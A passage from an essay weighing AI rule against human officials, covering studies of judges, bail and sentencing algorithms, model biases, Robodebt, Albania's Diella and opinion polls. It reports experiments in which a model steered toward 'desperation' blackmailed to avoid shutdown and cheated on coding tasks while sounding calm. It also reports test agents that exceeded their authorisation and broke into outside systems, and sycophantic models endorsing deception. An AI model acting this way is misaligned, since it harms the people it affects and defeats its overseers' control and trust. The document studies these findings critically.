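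Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if judges had followed the algorithm's ranking. Jailing the same number of people, but choosing the riskiest, would have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7%. Or the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed dates. The researchers also built a model that imitated the judges, and even that model did better than they did, presumably because it followed their general approach without their day-to-day inconsistency.

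Judges never learn whether the people they jail would have come back to court, so the data contain outcomes only for those they released. Judges may also have had good reasons for jailing the others that don't appear in the file. For example, one defendant may have shouted that he was leaving the state, while another with an identical record sat next to his worried mother.

The researchers' best answer to this used the differences between judges. Suppose defendants are assigned to judges at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 while a strict one releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and have the algorithm choose 10 of them to jail. They know what happened to the remaining 80, so they can compare that group's missed court dates with those of the strict judge's 80 without estimating anything. But the method can't show what would happen if the algorithm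 freed people whom even lenient judges jail, so the headline figures also relied on estimates for people who had stayed in jail. The gains are plausible, but they were simulated, and no judge in the study saw the algorithm's advice.

### When real judges got the score

Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, ran a field trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. This scoring system uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. In about 1,900 cases, chance determined whether the judge saw the system's score and recommendation, but the judge made the decision in every case.

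The advice had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There were some hints that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, which would have widened an existing difference between the sexes. It had no visible effect on racial differences.

Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues (2024) later analysed the trial in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* and found that the advice did not make the judge more accurate in deciding when to require cash bail. They also estimated that the score alone and a language model of the time would each have done worse than the judge.

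These results are much less favourable to machines than the New York simulation, but they don't directly conflict with it. The New York algorithm was more sophisticated than the Wisconsin score, and the simulation assumed that everyone would obey it. The Wisconsin judge was free to ignore the advice and may often have known things that the score left out. A trial of one simple tool in one county can't show what current AI could do. Still, a trial with real decisions is better evidence about advice than a simulation, and in this trial the score's good predictions did not lead to better decisions.

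### Repairs that keep the official

Human judgement is uneven enough to justify changing how officials work, but researchers have proposed much smaller changes than replacing them. Meier and colleagues suggest compulsory breaks for judges. Schoenholtz and colleagues recommend better training and more independent appeals for asylum cases, but not quotas for how many applicants a judge should accept. The law professor Stephen Legomsky also warned against drastic remedies for inconsistent asylum decisions, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*.

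Software could help by flagging a refusal when most judges would have granted asylum on the same file, and sending the case to a second judge. It could also tell a judge that her approvals fall every day before lunch, a pattern the Israeli boards apparently never suspected in their own decisions. Neither job requires the software to decide cases. An argument that it should decide them would have to compare it with a rested, well-trained judge who has the same software as an adviser, because a comparison with a tired judge working alone makes the argument look stronger than it is.

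Even a machine that won the fairer comparison would have shown only that it applies a rule well. The New York algorithm could rank defendants because the state's legislators had already decided that judges should consider whether a defendant would return to court. The legislators could have asked judges to weigh public safety too, or the harm that jail does to a defendant's children, and they could not have made that choice from bail records alone, however many they had.

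## Experiments on emotion and bias in AI judgement

Someone who calls AI free of emotional bias may mean that it has no feelings, that emotional content does not sway its output, or that it is unbiased. None of these claims implies the next, though people often assume otherwise.

Suppose developers train a program without feelings to decide which tenants may pay their rent late, using ten years of decisions by housing officers, who were more lenient with tenants who wrote heartbreaking letters. The program would learn the same leniency, so emotional content would sway its decisions even though it felt nothing. If the developers then removed the letters and left only income, arrears and postcode, letters could no longer sway the program, but it would still be harsher towards a neighbourhood that the officers had treated more harshly.

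A decision-maker with feelings can also keep them out of a decision, as when a judge pities a defendant but rules against him. Step 3 of the argument therefore depends less on whether AI feels anything than on whether its decisions change when they shouldn't, which experiments can measure.

### Two cases for real judges

Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. Each judge saw one of four versions of the case, which differed in two details. The defendant came across as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and the lower court's decision either agreed or conflicted with an earlier ruling.

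The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the share of judges who upheld the lower court differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, or about seven judges out of the about 16 assigned to each. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character.

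Spamann and Klöhn gave the same case to 91 students at elite law schools and got the opposite result (*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, 2024). The students followed the precedent and paid little attention to whether the defendant was likeable.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and it decided as the students had. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary drafted by another AI model and edited by Posner and Saran, describes their attempts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it outright to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

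The second case was a car accident. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied. Courts in Wyoming use the law of the place where the accident happened. Courts in South Dakota use the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which the researchers took to be the state where both drivers lived. If two people from Kansas crashed in Nebraska, a Wyoming court should apply Nebraska law and a South Dakota court should apply Kansas law. The researchers also varied which driver was more sympathetic.

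Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5 in their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*. GPT-5 chose the correct law every time, while the judges did so in only 52% of cases, according to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, OpenAI's o4-mini 79% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75%. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored 50%, about the same as chance. Being a machine therefore does not guarantee that an AI will follow rules consistently. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of those tested.

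The car accident experiment gives much less support to the idea that sympathy sways judges. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic driver. This experiment had nearly twice as many judges as the war crimes case, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) published on the blog Conflict of Laws, the researchers report that the judges did show some bias towards plaintiffs, whichever state's approach they were supposed to use. The evidence that sympathy sways judges but not AI comes mainly from one case and about 30 judges.

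GPT-5's result also provides little evidence about difficult cases, where the law leaves a judge undecided and sympathy is most likely to matter. If a model gets every answer right, its answers vary only with the law, so the test can't reveal any effect of sympathy.

The meaning of the 52% is uncertain too. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* explains that the experiment can't fully separate judges' difficulty with the type of rule from their preference for the law of a particular place. Phrases such as "most significant relationship" also give judges some discretion, so a few of the "errors" may have been deliberate.

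### Whether a judge should ignore sympathy

GPT-4o's indifference looks like a merit if the two war crimes defendants deserved equal treatment. They had the same case, and a defendant's appeal should not depend on whether the judge likes him. The judges did not mention the defendant's character, which makes the problem worse because a lawyer can appeal against a bad argument in a written judgment but can do little about a reason the judge left out.

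Posner and Saran argue instead that judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because people can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which Posner said that AI decides like a law student and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges.

That argument is weaker than it sounds. Experienced judges may be better than students at running a trial or spotting a dishonest witness but worse at ignoring a defendant's charm. The war crimes experiment also did not show that the judges' departures from precedent were wise. The researchers chose details about the defendant that had no legal relevance, and nobody checked whether the judges who responded to them reached fairer results.

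Posner's explanation of the models' behaviour is more persuasive. Models learn law largely from published opinions, which contain the reasons judges officially give for their decisions. The judges in the war crimes experiment wrote opinions that left out the defendant's character. A model trained on many opinions like those would learn that judges don't consider character, even if they do.

Judges can also be moved by a hard case without letting their feelings decide the outcome. In a published conversation with Rapoport, a law professor, the federal bankruptcy judge Norton says she will "hold [her] nose" and follow the law even if it forces her to set a bad precedent. She may then add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider. Software could similarly apply the rule and flag the case for a person. If someone reviewed the flagged cases, this would keep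 most of the consistency.

The dispute is harder to settle when the law gives no clear answer. Alston and Lehr, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), describe several such situations. The facts may be too new for the law to have been written with them in mind. A standard such as "reasonable care" may leave the verdict open even when the facts are clear. Or a judge may have to weigh things with no common measure, such as a child's need for a stable home and for time with her father. Alston and Lehr conclude that computation can't replace judgement in these cases, because people disagree about the underlying values and keep renegotiating them.

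This shows that a court can't get the answer from the rules alone, but it doesn't show that a person must supply the rest. A model can weigh a child's needs too, and its answer might be as sensible as a judge's. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports on a test of whether chatbots agree with people about what is reasonable. The chatbots did well in some areas and showed worrying trends in others.

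### Close to the average, far from each other

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of criminal sentencing, reports that every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The paper takes this to suggest that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

The result shows that the models had less noise, not that they were more accurate. In the earlier example, three judges would give 8, 12 and 16 months, and the program gives everyone 14. The program is 2 months from the judges' average of 12, while the judges are nearly 3 months from it on average. But if the right sentence is 8 months, the program is wrong by 6 months and the judges by only 4 on average. If all the judges share a bias, their average will contain it, and so will the judgements of a model that stays close to that average.

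Models can also disagree more sharply than the judges in that example. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports on a study in which models advised on whether to break a contract. Given the same facts, GPT-5 advised breaking it every time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Rizner works for a company that sells legal software, and newer models may answer differently. Lawyers have also argued for more than a century over whether a contract is a promise that people ought to keep or a choice between performing and paying damages. Being unemotional evidently doesn't settle which view is right. If a court replaced its judges with one of these models, the outcome of each case would depend on which model the court had bought.

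### Wording, flattery and other biases

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several chatbots with samples of Americans on moral dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. But they had a stronger omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful failure to act less harshly than an equally harmful action (*CogBias*, 2026). Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no".

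The second habit is worse than it may sound, because it can make a model contradict itself. If a minister asks whether to close a failing hospital, the model may answer no, and if she asks whether to keep it open, the model may answer no again. Philosophers disagree about whether omission bias is a mistake, because many think that killing is worse than letting someone die. But no moral theory implies that the hospital's future should depend on how the minister phrased her question.

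The researchers also compared models before and after the extra training that turns them into chatbots. The biases probably came from that training, which suggests that developers could reduce them. The models date from 2024, so the effect may be larger or smaller in newer models.

Other changes in wording also affect models' answers. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) gave models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and their preferences varied with which language the question was in. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi asked ChatGPT five legal questions, each phrased 2,000 ways, and found that the answers depended on the phrasing. This is a problem for judges who hope that models can supply objective evidence of what words mean. One American appeals judge asked a model whether an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" in an insurance policy, though the answer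 didn't decide the case. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen reject the claim that using AI this way makes judging more objective.

Language models flatter people without needing the ambition or fear that might lead a ruler's adviser to do so. They do this at least partly because developers train them on people's ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted that model more. A government that chose its AI by asking ministers which one they liked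 might therefore choose the one that flattered them most.

The evidence on political bias is mixed. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked thousands of Americans to rate models' answers to political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw most of the models as leaning left, though simple instructions to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. The study measured perceptions, and an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who dislikes it. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 had about 30% less political bias than its predecessors on the company's own test. It also found that its models stayed close to neutral on calm questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, which is direct evidence against the claim that emotional content does not sway AI.

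Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested AI models for racial and sex bias in hiring decisions. Instructions against discrimination seemed to work in simple tests, but they often failed once the researchers added realistic details about the company and told the model to be selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. People who expected AI to copy familiar prejudices might have looked for the opposite pattern and missed this one. Reading the models' written explanations would not have revealed the bias either, because they didn't mention race or sex.

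### Patterns that resemble emotions

Researchers at Anthropic have also looked for something resembling emotion inside the company's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, and particular patterns in those numbers often correspond to particular ideas. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), the researchers had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, recorded its internal activity, and extracted a pattern for each emotion. The patterns later became active in situations where a person might feel the same emotion.

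A pattern might accompany a decision without influencing it, so the researchers strengthened or weakened some of the patterns and watched what the model did. Strengthening the pattern for "desperate" made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a test where it faced being shut down, and more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. Strengthening the pattern for "calm" made such behaviour less likely. In some cases the model cheated more while its writing still sounded calm.

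This evidence comes from one company's artificial tests of its own model, and it would be more convincing if outside researchers reproduced the results with other models. If the results hold up, they undermine a common reason for thinking that AI is emotionally neutral. An official who reads a calm, tidy memo from a model can't rule out that something like desperation influenced the advice.

The experiment does not show whether the model feels anything. A model needs some representation of fear to predict what a frightened character will do next, but a novelist needs one too and can write the scene calmly. The patterns could affect decisions even if the model experiences nothing, and the argument for AI rule depends only on whether they have that effect.

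### Damasio's patients and the gambling task

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio challenged the assumption behind the argument so far, that emotion makes judgement worse. He drew largely on patients with damage to the lower middle part of the front of the brain. One of them, whom he called Elliot, had lost tissue there to a tumour and the operation to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and could list the options in a social problem and their likely consequences. But he could no longer hold a job, lost his savings in a bad business venture and went through two divorces. He described all this with almost no emotion.

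Damasio proposed that people link bodily feelings to the results of past choices. When a similar choice comes up, unease steers them away from a bad option before they have worked through the arguments. He thought that without these feelings, a person could analyse a choice endlessly and still choose badly.

Damasio and colleagues tested the idea with a card game in which players pick from four decks. Two decks pay $100 per card, but occasional penalties lead to a net loss of $250 over ten cards. The other two pay only $50 per card, but their penalties are smaller, so players gain $250 over ten cards. Healthy players gradually moved to the safer decks, while patients like Elliot kept returning to the risky ones. In a later version, healthy players, but not the patients, began to sweat slightly before choosing a risky card, apparently before they could explain what was wrong with it.

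Critics have offered explanations that depend less on emotion. Maia and McClelland (2004) questioned players more carefully and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they started choosing well, so the sweating may have accompanied knowledge rather than replaced it. Fellows and Farah (2005) pointed out that the risky decks pay well at first and impose their penalties later, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came sooner, patients with this kind of brain damage did about as well as healthy people, which suggests that the patients' main problem in the game may have been changing their minds.

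In another game, feelings made people do worse. Shiv and colleagues (2005) gave players 20 chances to keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that paid $2.50 or nothing. The average return on a bet was $1.25, so betting every time was the best plan. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet more often than healthy people and finished with more money, because healthy people became cautious after losing.

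These studies suggest that emotion helps human decisions in some settings and harms them in others, but we can learn little from them about whether a machine needs emotion. Elliot had lost part of a system that ordinary human judgement depends on. An AI may reach good decisions in some other way, just as a car with radar might manage without the sight a human driver needs.

### What compassion and guilt may reveal

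Some philosophers think emotion does more than help people choose. Martha Nussbaum argues in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) that emotions are judgements about what matters. On this view, someone who feels compassion for a family facing eviction recognises that their suffering is serious. Guilt can show a person that he owes an apology, even if he broke no rule. Peter Strawson (1962) wrote that resentment and indignation respond to the good or ill will that people show each other. An official who felt none of these emotions might read a whole file and miss what was important in it.

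Jonathan Bennett (1974) used an example from Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery but believes, as he was taught, that he is stealing Jim from his owner. When he has a chance to turn Jim in, he believes he should, but his sympathy for Jim stops him. Someone who strictly followed the law at the time would have sent Jim back. So lacking sympathy is an advantage only if the rules are good enough, and people living under bad rules often don't realise the rules are bad.

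One argument for detachment is that sympathy is selective. Aristotle described law as reason without desire, because passion can corrupt even the best rulers. Batson and colleagues (1995) told participants about a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness and let them move her up a waiting list for treatment, ahead of children who needed it more or had waited longer. About a third of those who tried to stay objective moved her up, compared with about three-quarters of those who imagined how she felt. Nobody had described the other children, who suffered just as much. The psychologist Paul Bloom uses this result in *Against Empathy* (2016) to argue that officials should rely on reasoning, guided by a more general concern for people's welfare.

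Bloom and Nussbaum disagree less than they first appear to. Bloom wants officials to care about people without sharing the feelings of whoever is in front of them. An official who cared about nobody would have no reason to run the waiting list fairly.

Whether AI can meet this standard depends on what emotion contributes. If compassion mainly helps people notice important facts, a model might identify them in other ways. GPT-4o could identify what was sympathetic about the war crimes defendant but gave it no weight, partly because of its training. A developer could train a different model to give sympathetic facts more weight, but legislators would first have to decide how much mercy they wanted from a court.

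Other philosophers may reply that noticing the facts isn't enough and that only a being capable of guilt can take wrongdoing seriously. This is a reason to doubt that a machine could be a fully moral ruler, but it doesn't show that it would make worse decisions. A family given an extra month to find a home has the same amount of time whether the official acted out of pity or because the guidelines allowed it.

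## Case reports and opinion surveys on machines with public power

No country has made a machine its ruler, but several have given software work that officials used to do. Australia's Robodebt scheme is among the best documented cases, because a royal commission (a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to appear) investigated it for nearly a year and published its report in July 2023.

### Robodebt

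Australians on welfare reported their earnings every fortnight, and the welfare agency Centrelink used each report to set that fortnight's payment. The tax office's records often showed only what an employer had paid someone over a whole year. Staff had long compared the two sets of records and investigated mismatches, for example by asking the employer for pay records. They managed about 20,000 of these reviews a year.

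The government began replacing this work in 2015, and the scheme went online the following year. It worked like this:

1. Software compared the yearly tax figure with the fortnightly reports and flagged any difference.
2. A letter told the person to go online and confirm or correct the figure. Correcting it could require payslips from five or more years earlier.
3. If the person didn't reply, or couldn't supply the fortnightly details, the software divided the yearly income evenly between the fortnights.
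4. The software recalculated each benefit payment from that average and sent a notice demanding the difference, often with a 10% penalty.

Step 3 could create a debt out of two accurate records. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on a benefit of $500 a fortnight, truthfully reporting that she earns nothing. To keep the rules simple, assume claimants can earn $150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and then lose 50 cents of benefit for every further dollar.

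She has earned 13 × $1,300 = $16,900, which the software averages over all 26 fortnights to get $650 each. It therefore treats her as having earned $650 in each fortnight she was unemployed. It calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by half of $500, or $250, in each of those 13 fortnights, and bills her $3,250. With the penalty she owes $3,575, although she received exactly what the law entitled her to.

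Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned $650 every fortnight of the year. It fails for people whose income varies, including many people on benefits, because they claim when they lose work and stop when they find it.

The law based these benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, so a yearly average could not prove that anyone had been overpaid. The scheme also reversed the burden of proof by leaving citizens to show that they owed nothing, when the government should have had to show that a debt existed. Deanna Amato challenged a notice for $2,754 in the Federal Court. After she sued, the department obtained her pay records and cut the debt to less than $2. The government conceded the case in November 2019.

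By then the error had spread widely. At its peak the software sent about 20,000 letters a week, as many as the cases staff had previously reviewed in a year. The government wrongly claimed about $1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about $750 million of it. According to figures put before the commission, the government had hoped to save more than $4.7 billion, but the scheme brought in about $406 million and cost about $971 million to run and then undo. Two mothers gave evidence about sons who had taken their own lives after Centrelink pursued them for debts. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

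Robodebt was fast, tireless and unemotional, as the first three steps of the argument for AI rule require. These qualities made the damage worse. An officer who misunderstood the law could have harmed a few hundred people in a year, and the first complaints might have reached a supervisor before the last letters went out. Different officers would have made different mistakes. The software had no noise, so it repeated the same bias in every case where it used the average. With a correct rule, equally fast software could have found real overpayments and underpayments cheaply.

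Robodebt was simple automation, not AI in the modern sense. The software did basic arithmetic, without learning or interpreting anything. The case is therefore weak evidence about the mistakes that current models would make. A good language model given both the legislation and the averaging rule might well detect the conflict between them.

But lawyers in the social services department had already warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. Tribunal members later rejected it in individual cases, and the department neither appealed against those rulings nor changed its method. A more intelligent machine would have helped only if someone had been required to act on its output.

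The commission could at least question the people involved. It found that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible when the scheme began and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. It recommended that agencies tell people in plain language when a decision is automated and give them a clear way to seek review. It also wanted independent experts to be able to examine the rules and algorithms behind such decisions.

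Newer software can serve similar policies. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes an American programme that pays companies to use AI to quickly reject "wasteful" treatments for patients on Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Schneier and Sanders point out that AI could just as easily shorten the wait for treatments that patients need. The officials who write the contract decide which purpose the software serves.

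### Albania's AI "minister"

Albania has come closest to putting an AI system in high office, at least in name, with Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for sun. The state's information technology agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). It started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where citizens apply for official documents.

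In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as a member of his new cabinet. He said it would manage and award all public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts, and that these would become completely free of corruption. The government gave no details of how people would supervise the system or protect it from manipulation, as Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* pointed out at the time.

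The case for Diella added incorruptibility to the argument from speed and calm. Rama called Albania "a country of cousins", where everyone knows someone, and argued that technology has no friends and does not fear reprisals. The government had Diella address parliament from a screen and say that it had no relatives to favour and no emotions to cloud its judgement of public data. But El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) also quotes Rama as saying that the government was not delegating final decisions, which is hard to reconcile with a system that awards every tender. Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if the minister made a mistake or helped a fraud, and suggested it would be the programmer.

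The legal basis was much more modest than the announcement. Two presidential decrees, one appointing the prime minister and one appointing his cabinet, also made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out these passages. They argued that the president had invented a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister duties that neither the constitution nor any law provides for.

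The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons, most of them procedural, a month later. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* explains that the passages applied to one person, the prime minister, and laid down no general rules, so the court could not review them as it would a law. The members of parliament also had no standing to complain that the president had intruded on the powers of other institutions, because they had not identified any power of their own that he had infringed.

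The court found nothing in the decrees that made Diella a member of the cabinet. According to the judgment quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), Diella is a computer program without legal personality, so the rules on who may become a minister don't apply to it. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the passages as unconstitutional.

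The court let the decrees stand because, in its view, Albania had never appointed an AI minister. The judges did not have to decide whether a president could appoint one, but their general remarks suggest that the attempt would fail. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* reports that the court held that public powers come from the constitution and the law, and that using technology cannot create, extend, transfer or replace them. Responsibility for anything done through an AI system stays with the official or body that holds the power. The formal answer to the opposition's question is therefore that the prime minister is responsible for running Diella, and whoever has the legal power to award a contract is responsible for the award.

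Rama, who heads the only government to present an AI as a minister, had taken much the same position two weeks before the ruling. He told the United Nations General Assembly that "no machine carries democratic legitimacy," according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), and that every decision affecting the public needs a legal mandate, a human institution and a name behind it.

Anti-corruption prosecutors accuse the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group, and have put both under house arrest. The authorities have seized more than €40 million in assets. *OCCRP*, an Albanian news report on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, adds that no court has convicted them and that prosecutors do not suspect wrongdoing in the contracts for Diella itself.

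Even so, the accusations expose a gap in the argument that a program can't be corrupted, because the people who write its instructions and choose its data have relatives they could favor. A system that ranked bids by published rules, using data that anyone could check, might still be harder to bribe than a committee, but Albania has not yet tested this.

In November 2026 the electronic system through which Diella is supposed to handle tenders did not yet exist. Rama said the government was ready to start building it, according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë*, a page from the government's Media and Information Agency. Diella is meant to assemble a file on each company from more than 40 public registers and to oversee technical specifications, price limits and the assessment of bids, while people still make the decisions.

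Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on tenders alongside Diella. *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that, contrary to what was first said, the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen" and that anyone with concerns could check it by hand. The change is sensible, and it makes Diella's role very different from that of a minister who awards every contract alone.

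Diella still works mostly as a help desk on e-Albania. The government counts more than 3 million interactions and some 160,000 documents since January 2025, according to a video message reproduced in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. As evidence that tenders are cleaner, Rama says the share of contracts negotiated without competition fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% last year. If his figures are right, earlier reforms must explain the drop, since Diella was not running the tenders.

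### Machines on the ballot

Election law has treated AI candidates much as the Albanian court treated Diella. In 2024 Victor Miller tried to run for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, on behalf of a chatbot called VIC, promising to let it make the decisions. The state's top election official objected that only a person can be a candidate. County officials put Miller on the ballot under his own name, and he lost. In Britain the same year, businessman Steve Endacott stood for Parliament as "AI Steve". He was the legal candidate and would have taken the seat himself.

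These rules keep the machine out of office but do little to stop an office-holder from obeying it. If Miller had won, he could have put every question to the chatbot and signed whatever orders it produced. They would have been binding because voters had elected him, just as a Brazilian bill that AI wrote in 2023 became law because human legislators passed it.

The Cheyenne campaign also showed that a mayor who governed by chatbot would depend on a private company that could withdraw the chatbot overnight. OpenAI cut off Miller's access to ChatGPT, saying that he had broken its rules on political campaigning.

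Companies don't always control their own systems, either. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that AI agents it was testing had exceeded their authorisation and broken into other organisations' computers. Public office consists largely of limited powers, so there is little reason to trust a system with a ministry if it oversteps its limits while its makers are testing it.

### What people tell pollsters

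Surveys can show how many people like the idea of AI governing, but not whether it would govern well. That number depends heavily on the question asked.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. About six in ten said that AI should play no role in "making decisions about how to govern the country", but about 70% would give it at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, which was the purpose of Robodebt. People can evidently reject rule by AI and still accept software that has a great deal of power over benefit claimants.

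AI does better in surveys about trust. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, runs regular surveys called Global Dialogues, each with about 1,000 people from dozens of countries. In 2025, participants tended to trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, though they had less trust in the companies that make the chatbots. The surveys are conducted online, so they probably miss many people who rarely use digital technology. Participants who trust a chatbot to help with a task such as filling in a tax form also may not want it to decide tax policy.

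A poll by the American firm Blue Rose Research tested a much more ambitious form of AI rule. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026), a blog interview with Anthropic's model Claude, reports that two-thirds of respondents rejected a life like that of well-kept pet dogs, blissful and free of material worries but with little role or control. Six in ten also rejected a benevolent superintelligence that prevents harm. Both figures are second-hand and best treated as rough.

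The second result is more interesting, because the first question compared people to dogs, which invites a refusal. The second asked respondents to assume that a superintelligence means well and prevents harm, and most still said no. This seems to conflict with Engel's tax experiment, in which participants apparently wanted a vote mainly as a means to a good result. But the two findings could be compatible. Engel's participants paid for their votes, while the survey respondents could say no for free. Some respondents may also have doubted that a superintelligence would stay benevolent, in which case they were rejecting a risk as well as a loss of control.

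Two older surveys from IE University in Spain illustrate how much wording can matter. In 2019 a quarter of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021 the university asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about cutting the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm, and 51% of the Europeans approved. The second question also offered fewer politicians, which many people would support whatever replaced them. But opinion may also have changed in two years, and the surveys covered different sets of countries.

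The university itself linked the 2019 result to growing mistrust of governments and politicians, which is a plausible reading of many such surveys. Respondents are comparing politicians whose scandals they know with a machine that has never governed. A voter who prefers the machine may only be expressing distrust of current politicians, so we shouldn't conclude that she wants AI to govern.

### Humans, machines and a mixture

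An experiment can separate these reactions better than a poll because it can describe the same decision to everybody and change only who makes it. Starke and Lünich (2020) did this with 572 people in Germany, using the European Union's budget. Some participants read that politicians would decide how to spend the money, some that an AI system would decide alone, and some that the AI would make proposals and politicians would have the final say. All then rated how legitimate they found the arrangement.

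Participants rated each arrangement on whether citizens had a say, whether the procedure was fair and open, and whether the results would be good. Politicians deciding without AI scored highest on citizens' say. On procedure and results, the mixed arrangement scored about as high as politicians alone. Participants tended to regard AI deciding alone as illegitimate.

These ratings measure perceived legitimacy in one country and predate modern chatbots, so the numbers could well be different now. Still, participants did not object simply because a machine was involved, and the mixed arrangement scored lower only on citizens' say. If that pattern holds more widely, a government could use AI heavily without losing much public acceptance, as long as elected people made the final decisions. It would also have a reason to keep them there just for show, since participants judged a description and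 could not see who was really deciding.

People who accept a decision are more likely to comply with it, which saves a government money and reduces conflict. A machine that most people rejected would probably govern less well than expected from its test scores, because its plans would depend on the cooperation of people who resented it.

But public acceptance of AI rule in a poll does not authorise it. If 51% of the passengers on the bus tell a pollster that the passer-by would make a better driver, they have not given her the job. They have not agreed to particular terms, such as which routes she would drive or how they could get rid of her, and they had no power to decide for the other 49%. A hostile poll would not prove that AI could never have a right to rule, either. It would count heavily if Simmons is right that only actual consent can create such a right, but much less if good results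 are enough.

A referendum would differ from an opinion survey because voters would know that their answers had consequences, and someone would have legal authority to ask the question. A pollster is closer to Brilmayer's window washer, who can ask the board any question but can't turn the answer into a decision.

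## The argument that better decisions justify rule

Even if popularity in a poll does not give a machine a right to rule, skill might. Step 5 of the argument is that whoever would govern better has the right to govern. This fits the view of instrumentalists, who think that a form of government can be justified only by the quality of its results. Some people who care about more than results have also thought that skill should help decide who rules.

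### Plato's pilot and Mill's extra votes

In the sixth book of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates compares a city to a ship. Owl Eyes' *Introduction and Analysis* summarizes the story, in which the captain towers over his crew but is slightly deaf, slightly blind and not much of a sailor. The sailors all want to steer, though they have never learned how and insist that nobody can learn. If the captain refuses them the helm, they drug him, tie him up and take the ship. Only one man has studied the winds and stars, and the sailors dismiss him as a star-gazer.

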